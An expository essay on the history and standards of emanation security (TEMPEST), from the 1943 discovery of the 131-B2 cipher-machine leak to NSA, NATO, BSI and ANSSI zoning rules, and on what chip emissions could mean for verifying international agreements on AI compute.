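# Emanation security standards as a precedent for AI chips and compute verification

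## What leaks from computing equipment, and why it matters for verifying AI compute

Emanation security is the practice of limiting the physical signals that electronic equipment gives off while it handles secrets. Every computer emits radio waves, draws a fluctuating current and gives off heat, and many make noise. These signals can carry traces of the data inside the machine. The United States began trying to suppress them in the 1940s, after engineers found that a wartime cipher machine was leaking the messages it enciphered. The government's cover name for the problem, TEMPEST, now also refers to the standards that limit such leakage. The same physics applies to the chips that train and run AI models. Developers want to keep those models secret, and governments may one day want to check what the chips are doing.

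The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *compromising emanations* as unintentional signals that would disclose the information a piece of equipment processes if someone intercepted and analysed them. *Side channel* is a broader term for any physical by-product of computation from which someone can infer something about that computation. NIST's entry for it includes execution time as well as power consumption and electromagnetic emanations, so a program that takes longer on some inputs than others has a side channel even if it radiates nothing. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Emission Security* adds stray light, heat and sound.

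In a covert channel, someone sends information on purpose. NIST's definition requires two cooperating parties who transfer information in violation of a system's security policy. Side channels and covert channels can use the same physical medium. For example, fluctuations in a machine's power draw are a side channel when an outsider reads them against the operator's wishes, and a covert channel when an insider produces them for an accomplice to read.

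### Why a chip's emissions depend on its work

Digital circuits represent each bit as a high or low voltage. To change a bit, transistors switch and move a small electric charge, which takes energy. The brief current also creates an electromagnetic field around the wire. A bit that keeps its value causes much less activity. A chip's power draw at each instant therefore depends on how many bits are changing, which depends on the operation and its inputs. Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2011) state in *Introduction to differential power analysis* that measurements of a chip's power contain information about both its operations and its data.

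The principle is older than the microchip. *TEMPEST: A Signal Problem*, a once-secret 1972 article from the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes cipher machines that made the voltage on the power line fluctuate with the number of rotors moving.

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as a data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). Most of that arithmetic is multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. An accelerator spreads the work over many small units that each multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. *SystemC Model of Power Side-Channel Attacks Against AI Accelerators* (2023) models a grid of such units and calculates the energy each operation uses from the bits that flip. That energy depends on the hardware, the type of operation and the inputs.

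Measurements on real GPUs also show that input values affect power draw. Bhalachandra and colleagues had an NVIDIA A100 multiply matrices of 16,384 rows and columns, once with fixed values and once with random ones. The random values raised average power by 67% and slowed the calculation by about 4%, according to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026). The original paper, *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), suggests bit flips as the likely cause, since the chip has 3,456 units for this kind of arithmetic, each with 192 input bits that can change from one cycle to the next. Gregersen and colleagues, whose 2024 study the *Olmo-core* paper also reviews, found power changes of nearly 40% on the same type of GPU while the average running time stayed constant to the microsecond, so the power draw carried information about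 the inputs and the running time carried almost none.

This does not mean that anyone could recover the numbers from a chip's total power. That total is a sum over thousands of units working at once, and many different sets of numbers produce the same sum.

### How the signals travel and what weakens them

Radio waves spread through the air, while other signals pass into nearby conductors and travel along power cables, telephone lines and even water pipes. The NSA's *TEMPEST* article puts the reach at half a mile or more through the air in some cases, and a mile or more along conductors, though these figures date from when equipment used relays and motors. Sound is harder to exploit. NSA analysts found that a microphone outside the room rarely picked up enough, and that a sheet of paper between a keyboard and the microphone usually spoiled the recording. In modern machines, fans and disk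 drives can give acoustic clues to patterns of computation, but IEEE's overview *Tempest / Data Security* says this channel carries little information per second. Heat is also slow, because a chip and its cooling system take time to warm up and cool down, which blurs rapid changes together.

What an eavesdropper can learn depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the power of the wanted signal divided by the power of the background noise. The ratio is often given in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the signal and the noise are equally strong, and every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power, so 20 dB is a factor of a hundred. In *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations*, Markus Kuhn (2005) treats this ratio as the quantity an emission standard has to cap. His formula multiplies the emission strength the standard permits by the eavesdropper's gains from a good antenna and from processing the recording,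 then divides by the losses over distance and through walls, the background radio noise and the receiver's own noise.

Distance is the easiest of these losses to predict. In open space the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so moving ten times further away weakens it by 20 dB. A signal 30 dB above the noise at 10 metres is 10 dB above it at 100 metres and 10 dB below it at a kilometre. Walls also weaken the signal, but by amounts that vary widely. Kuhn cites 3.8 dB for a double plasterboard wall and 7 dB for 200 mm of concrete block. For whole buildings he finds anything from 5 to 45 dB at some frequencies, and he advises that a standard should assume only about 5 dB. A shielded enclosure is a metal room or cabinet that weakens radio signals passing through its walls, by tens of decibels according to IEEE.

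Where the measuring equipment is therefore matters a great deal in judging an experiment. A probe at or close to the chip, which takes a near-field measurement, avoids nearly all of these losses, while a distant antenna, which takes a far-field measurement, is subject to all of them. Success in the near field is weak evidence that the same information would be recoverable at a hundred metres.

Noise also comes from the equipment itself. When many chips work side by side, an eavesdropper has to pick out one chip's emissions from those of the rest. An operator can also add noise deliberately through masking, which means emitting so many other signals that interception becomes difficult. Bell Laboratories proposed masking during the war, along with two remedies that reduce the signal, shielding and filters on power and signal lines.

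### What an observer might learn about an AI system

Developers use accelerators both to train models and to run them. In training, an algorithm passes large amounts of data through a model and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it to improve its outputs. In inference, the finished model answers requests. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of accelerators or more, working nearly in lockstep as they alternate between computing and pausing to exchange results. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating. Swings this large can cause problems for the power grid.

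*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains that a training run repeats its cycle about once a second, whereas the power draw of inference varies without a steady rhythm because the software that serves users adds and removes requests at every step. The paper tests this contrast on simulated power data, not on recordings from a large facility. If the contrast holds in practice, an observer could tell training from inference without knowing anything about the numbers inside the model.

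Learning about the model itself is harder, especially learning its weights. A model's architecture is its layout of layers and sizes, and its weights are the learned numbers that fill the layout. A large model has billions of weights. A trace is a recording of a physical signal while a device performs one computation. The architecture affects the broad shape of the trace because it determines which operations the chip performs, in what order and for how long. An individual weight affects only the small, data-dependent part of the signal, at the moments when the chip multiplies by that weight. Someone who learns only the architecture knows how a rival built the model but still has to train one, while someone who also has the weights can run a copy.

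### Checking how AI chips are used

Compute verification means checking that the owner of AI chips uses them as declared or agreed. Interest in it comes from proposals for international agreements on AI, which states may refuse to join if they cannot tell whether others comply. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives several reasons to start with the chips. Advanced AI requires them, large clusters are hard to overlook, computing power can be measured, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy and share.

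Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that satellites and spies reveal too little about what a rival's computers are calculating, so the state under inspection has to cooperate. They judge that nobody can yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible.

The literature takes the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover is the party whose compliance is in question, and the verifier is the party that checks it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, the prover may be a company or a government, and the verifier a government body or a third party. The prover confidentially declares which large clusters it owns and what it ran on them. The verifier then checks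 that the declaration is accurate and complete.

The paper confines itself to work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. Its hypothetical rules would have developers test leading models for dangerous capabilities, disclose how much computation went into training, or observe limits on models for military use. Another rule would halt the further development or wide release of a model while its risks remain unmanageable. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole job:

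- security features inside the AI chips, which log what the chips do
- network taps, which copy or fingerprint the traffic on data links for later checking
- analog sensors, which record physical quantities such as power draw
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with personnel
- national intelligence activities

The layers that depend on people could start with little preparation. A determined state could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress on them.

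### Three ways leakage bears on verification

Leakage can expose the prover's secrets, carry information outside the links the verifier monitors, and provide evidence of what the chips are doing.

The familiar danger of leaks is that they expose secrets. A sensor that the verifier installs beside a chip is well placed for eavesdropping, and Baker and colleagues warn that sensors and network taps could contain hidden functions for espionage. Secrets could also leak from the verifier's own computers. In one of their proposals, the verifier re-runs samples of the prover's work on a small cluster that the verifier supplies and operates, while people the prover trusts control the space around it. The cluster might leak the prover's data along wires or as electromagnetic waves, and blocking the waves may require a large Faraday cage, a shielded enclosure. Parties outside the agreement could also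 try to eavesdrop. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes such concerns as part of a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which even basic facts about location or computing capacity may reveal something of strategic value.

A network tap records the traffic on one data link. If chips could exchange data by a physical route that no tap covers, the record would be accurate but miss part of the computation. Such a route would be a covert channel, with the prover deliberately sending and receiving the data.

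Leakage can give a verifier useful evidence. A power meter clamped around an input cable stays outside the hardware that the operator controls, so the verifier need not trust the prover's chips or staff, as Kimpson and colleagues point out. According to Baker and colleagues, signs of a hidden workload might include chips that use more power than the declared work needs, declared work that seems to run too slowly, or a physical signature that does not fit the declaration. However, the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that a power meter cannot show what is happening inside the computation. This limit makes the readings weaker evidence, but it may also make the meter easier for a prover to accept.

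These concerns conflict. An enclosure that stops a model's weights from leaking and blocks hidden radio links also keeps electromagnetic evidence from a verifier outside. A sensor sensitive enough to distinguish workloads may record more than the prover agreed to reveal. Much depends on the signal-to-noise ratio for each piece of information. At a building's power input, for example, the repeating pattern of a training run may be well above the noise, while the effect of any single weight is far below it.

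Governments wrote their emanation standards for operators of cipher equipment who wanted to stop leaks. A communications centre that fitted filters or kept strangers out of the surrounding area was protecting its own messages, so it had no reason to sabotage the filters. According to Kuhn, the goal of such a standard is an upper bound on the signal-to-noise ratio an eavesdropper could achieve. A prover who wants to guard its weights has the same goal. The bound is less useful against a prover who sends information out on purpose, because a limit on accidental emissions does not restrain deliberate ones, and the prover would maintain the shielding while benefiting from any gap in it. A verifier who relies on leakage as evidence needs a guaranteed minimum signal instead, measured at a sensor the prover has not tampered with.

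## How the United States discovered the problem in its own cipher machines

During the Second World War the US Army and Navy enciphered much of their teletypewriter traffic with the 131-B2, a mixing device that Bell Telephone supplied. A teletypewriter sends each character as five electrical pulses. The mixer combined each character of the message with a character of key, taken from a punched tape or from a rotor machine called SIGTOT, and sent out the result. Such a cipher is unbreakable if the key is random and never reused. But the mixer still had to handle the original message, or plain text, in order to encipher it.

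In 1943 a researcher at a Bell laboratory noticed by chance that an oscilloscope across the room spiked whenever a 131-B2 mixer moved on to the next character. He studied the spikes and found he could read the plain text from them. The story comes from the NSA's 1972 article *TEMPEST* and, in nearly the same words, from a lecture by the NSA veteran David Boak. In *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, Boak (1973) identifies a main source of the radiation as the mixer's relays, switches that small electromagnets open and close to form each character. The online Crypto Museum explains that the five relays for a character did not operate at quite the same moment, so an eavesdropper could reconstruct the character from their separate signals.

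Bell, which had assured the military that the equipment was secure, now told the Signal Corps, the Army's communications branch, that it was not. Officers there doubted that anyone could exploit such faint signals in the field, and they would not halt enciphered traffic in wartime over what they considered a laboratory curiosity. They asked for proof, so Bell's engineers tried to read the traffic of a Signal Corps cryptocentre, an office that enciphered messages, on Varick Street in New York. They worked from a building on the opposite side of the road, roughly 80 feet (24 metres) away. The engineers recorded signals for about an hour, and three or four hours later they had produced about 75% of the plain text.

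The test targeted a working office in a city, so it answered the officers' objection. The engineers did have the advantage of knowing how the mixer worked. Neither account records how many machines were running, or whether the useful signals came through the air or along wires. The speed was exceptional for the time, and according to the NSA article, later teams rarely equalled it. By the time of Boak's lecture, technicians could sometimes feed an intercepted signal straight into a teletypewriter, which printed the secret text as it arrived.

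### Three remedies and a rejected machine

The Signal Corps then asked Bell to explore the effect and suppress it. Within about six months Bell had found that the mixer leaked through radio waves, currents in its attached wires, and the magnetic fields around its relays. The magnetic fields mattered least, because even strong ones died away within about 30 feet. Bell proposed shielding against the radio waves and magnetic fields, filters against the currents on power and signal lines, and masking, mainly against the radio waves.

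Each remedy had drawbacks, which Boak traces to the wide range of frequencies at which a machine could leak. Five copies of one model might radiate at different frequencies and strengths, and a single machine could change from day to day as humidity varied or its contacts wore. A shield therefore had to stop many different signals. A filter had to be nearly perfect, which made it large, heavy and expensive. On a signal line, it also had to let the legitimate cipher text through. Masking could interfere with television sets and aircraft beacons, which the officials who managed radio frequencies did not want.

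Bell built a modified mixer, the 131-A-1, with shielding and filters. It had to enclose almost the entire machine to contain the signals, and the Signal Corps rejected the design. The enclosure trapped heat, made maintenance extremely difficult and limited the operators' access to the controls. Units also couldn't have installed the changes in the field with a kit, so every mixer would have had to go back for rebuilding.

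The Signal Corps instead warned its commanders and advised them to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around each communications centre. This was a weak response to the Varick Street test, because the zone extended only about 50 feet from its middle and Bell's engineers had read the traffic from 80 feet away.

### The 1951 rediscovery and the 200-foot zone

The problem was then forgotten for about seven years. Most of the people who knew about it returned to civilian life, and the services scattered or destroyed the files. In 1951 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) rediscovered the leak while experimenting with the same 131-B2, and reported reading plain text about a quarter of a mile down the signal line. Invention & Technology's *The Berlin Spy Tunnel Affair* may describe the same finding. It credits Carl Nelson of the CIA's communications office with discovering that American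 cipher machines sent a faint echo of the original message along with the enciphered one.

Engineers quickly built filters for the power and signal lines. These worked fairly well but did nothing about the radio waves. To address those, the Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA), the NSA's predecessor, wrote to all US signals-intelligence stations and gave them three options. A station could control the ground for 200 feet (61 metres) in every direction around its cryptocentre, run at least ten teletypewriters at once so that their signals masked one another, or obtain a waiver on grounds of operational necessity. Boak dates the letter "Nov. 1953?", but AFSA had become the NSA a year before that, so the letter was probably earlier.

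The *TEMPEST* article calls the 200-foot figure "quite arbitrary". It was the largest zone that officials thought most stations could maintain. Nobody had evidence that interception became impractical at that distance, though officials knew it would be very difficult with the instruments of the day. If the signal spreads as it would in open space, it is about 8 decibels weaker at 200 feet than at 80, roughly a factor of six. A better antenna or receiver could make up much of that loss.

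Later tests showed how much the right distance depended on the machine. According to Boak, ordinary teletypewriters and mixers were hard to exploit much beyond 200 feet, so the guess was reasonable for them. The Flexowriter, an automatic typewriter that intelligence agencies wanted for preparing computer data, was far easier to exploit. In field tests, interceptors could typically read it from more than 1,000 feet, and in some cases from as far as 3,200 feet, even amid heavy electrical noise.

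The ten-machine rule had no better basis. Neither account mentions a test of whether ten machines were enough. If ten teletypewriters produced equally strong signals that overlapped completely, each one's signal would be about 10 decibels weaker than the combined signal of the other nine. Real machines might overlap less, since Boak reports that even machines of the same model radiated at different frequencies. Data centres raise the same question of how many machines must run together to hide the signal from any one of them.

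### Power lines, sound and signals at the source

The rediscovery prompted the agency to test every other cipher machine in its inventory, and all of them radiated. Rotor machines also leaked through their power supply. A rotor is a wired wheel that turns during encipherment to keep changing the cipher. In the late 1940s Ryan Page, an American cryptologist, had walked past a cryptocentre, heard the rotors clunking inside, and wondered what an enemy could do if it knew which ones were moving. Analysts concluded that this would harm security, and filed their assessments away. Now the voltage fluctuations on the power line gave an eavesdropper a possible way to learn which rotors were moving. Such clues to a machine's inner workings could lead to its key, and someone with the key could read every message enciphered under it.

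By 1955 engineers had tried several ways to suppress the leaks. They rebuilt teletypewriters so that all the relays for a character operated together and produced one spike instead of five. The spike's size still varied by character, presumably because different characters moved different numbers of relays, and analysts could still read it quickly. A ten-wire system that would have made every character radiate identically proved too hard to keep in balance. Hydraulic machinery was too cumbersome, and new batteries and motor generators did little for the power-line problem. The engineers also kept finding new leaks, and their superiors complained that they should fix some of the old ones first.

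One of the new leaks was sound. Microphones outside the room seldom worked, but directional ones could pick up a machine from hundreds of feet away if nothing stood in between. The more practical threat was a microphone already in the room, such as a telephone that was bugged or left off the hook. Ordinary soundproofing tiles made the recording clearer by absorbing echoes. In one test, technicians put a small cipher machine called the KL-15 a few feet from a telephone handset at Fort Meade in Maryland and recorded it from another handset about 25 miles away. Each key on the keyboard had its own recognisable sound in the recording, even though the telephone system encrypted the call.

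The Naval Research Laboratory developed a better remedy in late 1956. Its engineers weakened the signals instead of trying to contain them, by running the critical components on one or two volts rather than 60 or 120. The NSA built several hundred tape mixers on this principle, with a little shielding and filtering. Signals that had been theoretically exploitable at half a mile were now undetectable beyond 20 feet.

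Operators resisted this remedy too. They argued that low voltages would make the equipment less reliable, especially when it had to drive several devices or distant ones. The NSA therefore made low-voltage operation optional on a number of machines, and almost all the installations went ahead without full suppression, including the network for urgent intelligence reports, which the NSA controlled more than any other. People whose job was to keep messages moving would accept only so much inconvenience to guard against a threat they could not see, and the heat inside the 131-A-1 had been another such inconvenience.

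In 1958 the armed services adopted a joint policy of not using equipment that radiated farther than a typical site could control, a distance they set at 50 feet. Boak calls this figure "somewhat arbitrary," but designers needed a limit to work to.

### Signs that other states knew

The NSA article presents several incidents as hints that foreign governments had found the same effect. It mentions reports from behind the Iron Curtain dating back to 1953, without details, and describes more specifically a set of Soviet standards from 1954 for suppressing radio interference. These were much stricter for teletypewriters and other communications equipment than for industrial motors or diathermy machines, which heat body tissue with high-frequency currents, even though teletypewriters produced much less interference. The article implies that Soviet officials were using interference control as a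 cover for suppressing compromising signals. That is possible, but teletypewriters often stand close to sensitive radio receivers, which would be an ordinary engineering reason for a strict limit. The article gives neither the limits nor the frequencies they covered, so the standards are suggestive at most.

The antenna found in Japan in 1962 is stronger evidence. An officer at a small US intelligence detachment was routinely inspecting the 200-foot zone around his cryptocentre. The Japanese government controlled a hospital across the street, about 100 feet away. The officer noticed a dipole antenna hidden under the eaves of the hospital's carport, with wires running through the wall. It was gone by the next day, before anyone could examine it. All the television antennas on the hospital roof faced Tokyo except one, which pointed at the cryptocentre.

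Someone had evidently been trying to receive radio signals in secret. The short distance also suggests the signals were faint, because an eavesdropper can pick up deliberate transmissions from much further away. The incident does not show who installed the antenna or whether they recovered any plain text. The zone rule had a practical weakness here, since the officer could inspect the hospital but had no authority over it.

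In 1964 American officials disclosed that more than 40 microphones had been found in the US embassy in Moscow. The concrete ceiling above the communications area also contained a large metal grid with a wire leading away from it, and another wire ended in a mesh of hair-thin strands. The NSA had found that ordinary microphones like these could record cipher machines well enough to exploit, but it thought the Soviets had probably planted them to overhear conversations. That purpose is a less natural explanation for the grid, though the article does not say what the grid was for. Boak adds that the embassy's cipher equipment was already in shielded, soundproof rooms, so the NSA reported that in its best judgement the traffic had been safe.

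Overall, Boak thought that a very few US installations were probably under attack, and that hostile success, "if any, is fragmentary" and achieved at great cost. He based this partly on the NSA's own experience of trying to recover intelligence from American sites under field conditions. In the second volume of his lectures, *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (1981), he remarks that vulnerabilities remained easier to define than the threat. The threat is harder to define because foreign agencies do not publish what they have intercepted, whereas a laboratory can measure what a machine leaks.

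### How far to trust the record

There is good reason to believe the central story. The NSA wrote it for readers with security clearances, and it includes details that reflect poorly on the agency, such as a seven-year lapse, arbitrary safety distances and remedies that operators refused. Boak also had access to some of Bell's records from the period, which would have partly made up for the files the services had lost.

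The account of the discovery still comes essentially from one agency. *The Discovery of TEMPEST* (Schneier, 2009) names Jeffrey Friedman as the writer of the 1972 article, but much of the article's wording matches Boak's 1966 lecture, so the two texts do not independently confirm each other. Later official histories rely on the same source. Senator Wyden's office (2026) released a January 2026 Congressional Research Service memorandum that takes most of its account of the discovery and early countermeasures from the NSA article. The memorandum also notes that much about TEMPEST remains classified.

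The NSA released the article in 2007 but withheld the text under the headings "Seismics", "Flooding" and "Anomalies". Boak's lecture, which the government released more fully in 2015, describes anomalies as tiny irregularities in the shape or timing of the enciphered transmission's pulses that may carry traces of the plain text. An eavesdropper could study them from anywhere the transmission reached, so a control zone would not help. Boak knew of no proven case in which this had endangered real traffic.

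The distances were measured on machines that handled one character at a time, many of them with relays running on 60 volts or more, so nobody can convert them into a safe distance for a modern chip. They also do not imply that electronics removed the problem. Boak already warned that very fast pulses rise sharply and are difficult to suppress, and that a crowded circuit board leaves too little room to keep secret signals away from the wires that lead outside.

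## What the emanation standards require, and how much of them is public

The control zones of the 1950s were based on guesses about distance. A modern emanation standard replaces much of that guesswork with measurement. It defines which signals count as compromising, prescribes a laboratory test for finding them and limits their strength. It also sorts equipment into classes according to how close an eavesdropper could come. Operators use the classes to match equipment to a site, since a machine that leaks a little may be acceptable in the middle of a guarded compound but not in an office with a stranger next door.

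The best-documented American standard is the NSA's *Compromising Emanations Laboratory Test Requirements, Electromagnetics* (1992), better known as NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92. In October 1999, the NSA responded to a Freedom of Information Act request for 22 TEMPEST documents by releasing parts of two, including this one. It removed about half of the standard's 172 pages. The remaining text gives a fair picture of the method but lacks the numbers needed to apply it.

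### How the test works

The standard covers equipment that handles classified information or certain sensitive information specified in a US defence statute. It would not cover equipment that handles a company's model weights unless the weights fell into one of those categories.

Engineers call a signal *red* if it carries secrets in readable form, and *black* if it carries nothing secret or only encrypted text. A laboratory starts by listing the red signals inside the equipment. It then runs the equipment in every operating mode inside a chamber, normally a shielded one, where background signals stay below the limit. Testers measure the radiation with an antenna one metre away and also measure what escapes along power lines and other cables.

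Testers can look for correlated emanations, which vary in step with a red signal, or they can record the strongest emissions of any kind and compare them with the limit. If all emissions stay below the limit, the equipment passes, and normally nobody has to establish whether they carried information. Equipment that passes may therefore still leak information, but only faintly.

When an emission exceeds the limit, the laboratory must judge whether it discloses the data. Some emissions vary with the data without disclosing it, and the NSA calls these data-related rather than compromising. The government reserves the right to decide whether a laboratory has identified a data-related emission correctly.

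The standard measuring point is one metre away, but the NSA warns that equipment which passes may still radiate compromising signals further out, and that how a site installs it can make a large difference. The standard also applies only to complete pieces of equipment. The NSA calls a test of a single part, such as a power supply, meaningless from a TEMPEST standpoint. By that reasoning, a laboratory would have to test a whole server with its cables rather than a bare accelerator.

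### What the NSA withheld

The limits fill three appendices, one for each level of protection, and all 30 pages are blank in the copy the NSA released in 1999. The NSA also removed most of the rules for sorting equipment into test categories and most of the text on which frequencies to search. A separate document explains the technical basis for the limits, but it is confidential too, so someone who obtained the limits would still not know what the NSA had assumed about the eavesdropper's antenna, distance or skill.

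The standard applies only up to certain data rates, and the NSA removed the figures. This gap matters particularly for AI chips, because an outsider cannot tell whether the standard was meant to cover the speeds of a modern accelerator. An illustrative test plan in the appendices includes searches up to 10 gigahertz, which suggests that the standard was written for fairly fast equipment, but the plan is only an example.

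The second gap concerns circuits that move many bits at once. In the surviving definitions, *transition density* is the number of bits that change between one word of data and the next. Much the same quantity drives an accelerator's power draw. The NSA evidently knew by 1992 that transition density mattered, because it wrote an appendix on testing equipment with such circuits, but it removed nearly all of that appendix except the captions.

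### Levels, zones and distances

The American standard has three levels. Equipment that meets Level I is acceptably protected on its own, against both radiated signals and signals on cables. Levels II and III cover only radiated signals and assume a protected site around the equipment. NIST's glossary entry *TEMPEST certified equipment or system* ranks the levels by how well they contain classified signals, with Level I the highest.

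NATO's equivalent is SDIP-27, which has levels A, B and C. The trade site Test & Measurement Tips gives distances of 1, 20 and 100 metres for TEMPEST testing. These are probably the eavesdropper's assumed distances rather than the test antenna's, since the American standard places the antenna at one metre for every level.

SDIP-27 is not public, but some governments that use it have published parts of the system around it. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, explains its rules in *La protection contre les signaux compromettants* (2014). Level A equipment meets the strictest limits. Commercial equipment can also qualify through a shorter test that covers only the electric field it radiates. It becomes "zone 1" equipment if it meets the Level B limit for that field, or "zone 2" equipment if it meets only the Level C limit. Measurement teams also grade rooms by how much the building weakens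 a signal on its way out. ANSSI publishes these definitions but restricts the two directives containing the detailed rules for zoning and installation.

Germany publishes more about distance. Its Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, grades a location by how much a signal would weaken before reaching the edge of the controlled area. BSI's *The National Zoning Model of Emission Security* expresses that loss as the distance in open space that would weaken the signal by the same amount. A metal-lined room can therefore count as further from the edge than it is. With 14 decibels of shielding, a room 20 metres from the edge would count as 100 metres away. The BSI warns that masonry, concrete and glass provide little shielding, which is consistent with Kuhn's advice to assume that a building provides only about 5 decibels.

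BSI's *Availability of shielded devices* then matches each zone to a class of device:

| Equivalent distance to the boundary | Device class for information up to SECRET | Device class for information up to CONFIDENTIAL |
|---|---|---|
| Zone 0: over 8 m, up to 20 m | Level A | Zone 1 |
| Zone 1: over 20 m, up to 100 m | Zone 1 | Zone 2 |
| Zone 2: over 100 m, up to 1,000 m | Zone 2 | Zone 3 |
| Zone 3: over 1,000 m | Zone 3 | Zone 3 |

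If the secret limits simply follow the loss of signal over open space, a Zone 2 device is allowed to radiate about 14 decibels more than a Zone 1 device, and a Zone 3 device another 20 decibels. The distances would then reveal how far apart the limits are, but not the absolute limit for any class.

According to the BSI, many unmodified commercial devices meet the Zone 3 requirements. A large data centre with the equivalent of a kilometre of open space around it might therefore need little special equipment, even for SECRET work. But the BSI's table is for office devices such as computers and printers, and does not address thousands of accelerators running together.

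### One machine or every machine

Boak reported that copies of the same cipher machine could radiate quite differently, so a standard also needs a rule on how many units to test. The American and German authorities have chosen different rules for commercial products. NSA's *Zoned Equipment* describes a list of ordinary products that laboratories tested against part of the 1992 standard. A listing meant that one unit from a production line had passed, and it was not a certification.

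In Germany, each model must pass a full test, and every unit must then pass a short measurement before it handles classified information. The approval covers one exact configuration. Under the BSI's Technical Guideline 03305, adding a network card or a second monitor voids it. If a supplier replaces a component with one that is not on the approved list, the result is a new product that needs a new approval. A system that combines parts from systems that each passed separately must also go through the process again.

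These rules are strict because a leak can depend on how the parts interact. They suit a desktop computer that stays the same for years, but the operator of a large AI cluster regularly replaces failed hardware and rearranges cables, so would have to seek approval repeatedly.

### Wires, rooms and metal walls

Equipment that passes its test can still leak through its surroundings. A black cable that runs close to a red one can pick up the red signal and carry it out of the building. Installation rules therefore keep red and black equipment apart. The American rules are in NSA's *Red/Black Installation Guidance* (1995), which the agency released after a requester appealed.

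ANSSI requires a space around red equipment that contains no unnecessary conductors. It also warns about microphones in black equipment, which recalls the NSA's experiments with telephone handsets. ANSSI estimates that an eavesdropper can pick up radiated signals from a few tens of metres away and conducted signals from several hundred. The distance can be very long if a red signal accidentally couples into a radio transmitter. The estimates in metres are much shorter than the half-mile and mile in the NSA's 1972 article, but both sets are round figures given without a description of the equipment involved.

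The protection a site needs also depends on who might be listening. *NSTISSI 7000*, an American instruction from 1993, sets out how officials should choose countermeasures for a facility. The surviving text refers to political risks and the intelligence capabilities within the target country, so the same machine could need more protection in one capital than in another.

The alternative is to put everything inside a shielded enclosure. For EU classified information, the Council of the EU allows an organisation either to combine zoned rooms with tested equipment or to operate its systems in an enclosure. The US specification for enclosures is NSA 94-106, from 1994. Kuhn reports that it requires 100 decibels of attenuation, so only one part in ten billion of a signal's power gets through the wall.

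American intelligence agencies also have rules for whole rooms. Intelligence Community Directive 705 governs sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the secure rooms in which staff handle the most closely held intelligence. According to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) memorandum that Senator Wyden's office released, SCIF design combines distance, shielding and filters. The technical specifications for building SCIFs are public. The government is more open about how to build a secure room than about how strong a signal may be when it reaches the wall. This makes some sense, because construction firms need to know what to build, while a published emission limit would show foreign agencies how faint a signal the NSA thinks someone can exploit.

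### Public limits with other purposes

Nearly every computer on sale meets a published emission limit, but that limit exists to protect radio and television reception. CISPR 22, the international standard that Kuhn examined, limits the field from household equipment at a distance of 10 metres to 30 decibels above one microvolt per metre for frequencies from 30 to 230 megahertz, and to 37 decibels from 230 to 1,000 megahertz. Broadcasters aim to deliver 50 to 60 decibels on the same scale. The limits are about 20 decibels lower so that a computer does not interfere with a neighbour's reception.

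Kuhn points out that an eavesdropper, who isn't trying to receive a broadcast, can choose a quiet part of the spectrum, aim a good antenna and combine repeated copies of a signal. The only interference is then background noise, which is far weaker than a broadcast. The official measuring method is also unsuitable, because it weights each disturbance by how much it would annoy a human listener. It therefore gives little weight to rare pulses, which may still carry data.

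"Low-radiation" monitors offered no more protection. The Swedish standard behind them addressed health concerns and covered only fields below 400 kilohertz, whereas compromising signals from screens typically lie between 3 megahertz and 3 gigahertz.

Standards for cryptographic modules, the hardware and software that carry out encryption, aim to protect secrets. The current US standard is FIPS 140-3. Its international companion for side channels, ISO/IEC 17825, sets out how to test whether physical measurements of a module depend on the secret key. Testers take many measurements while the module works with different values, and the module fails if the groups of measurements differ by more than chance would explain.

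The module test differs from a TEMPEST test mainly in the attacker's assumed position. A TEMPEST limit caps the strength of emissions at some assumed distance from the device. In the module test, the attacker is assumed to be able to take measurements at the device itself, so testers check whether those measurements contain any trace of the key. A module could therefore fail even if its emissions are too weak to read from the next room, or pass while radiating strongly if nothing in its emissions depends on the key.

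The statistical approach is attractive for an agreement between states because everyone can know the method and the pass mark. Applying it to AI would take further work. A cipher key is short, and the chip's designers know exactly where the chip uses it. For an AI model, someone would first have to decide whether the test should cover the weights, the architecture, the users' requests or all of them.

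### Attempts at an open limit

In his 2005 paper, Kuhn proposed that civilian engineers write their own emanation standard from published data. He thought secrecy confined the market to a few cleared defence contractors and left ordinary designers untrained, so that they missed cheap remedies early in a design. He thought it also kept buyers of certified equipment from knowing how much protection they were getting. He wanted outside scientists to check the data, so that the interests of agencies that intercept signals could not influence the limits.

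To show that it was possible, Kuhn calculated a limit for the radio signals that computer screens give off. He set the highest acceptable signal-to-noise ratio at 0 decibels, because readable text needs about 10. He then put a number on each of the other terms in his formula:

- Moving from the test distance of 1 metre to 30 metres costs the eavesdropper 30 decibels.
- Walls cost another 5.
- Background radio noise at a quiet site is 27 decibels above one microvolt per metre.
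- The receiver's own noise adds 10.
- A directional antenna small enough to hide behind a window gains 16.
- Averaging 32 repetitions of the picture gains 15.

Factors expressed in decibels are added rather than multiplied, so the highest permissible field at one metre is 0 + 30 + 5 + 27 + 10 − 16 − 15 = 41 decibels above one microvolt per metre. After adjusting for distance and bandwidth, Kuhn found this limit to be 61 decibels stricter than the interference limits, a factor of more than a million in power. The unadjusted figure is higher than the interference limits because it applies at a tenth of the distance and to a much wider band of frequencies.

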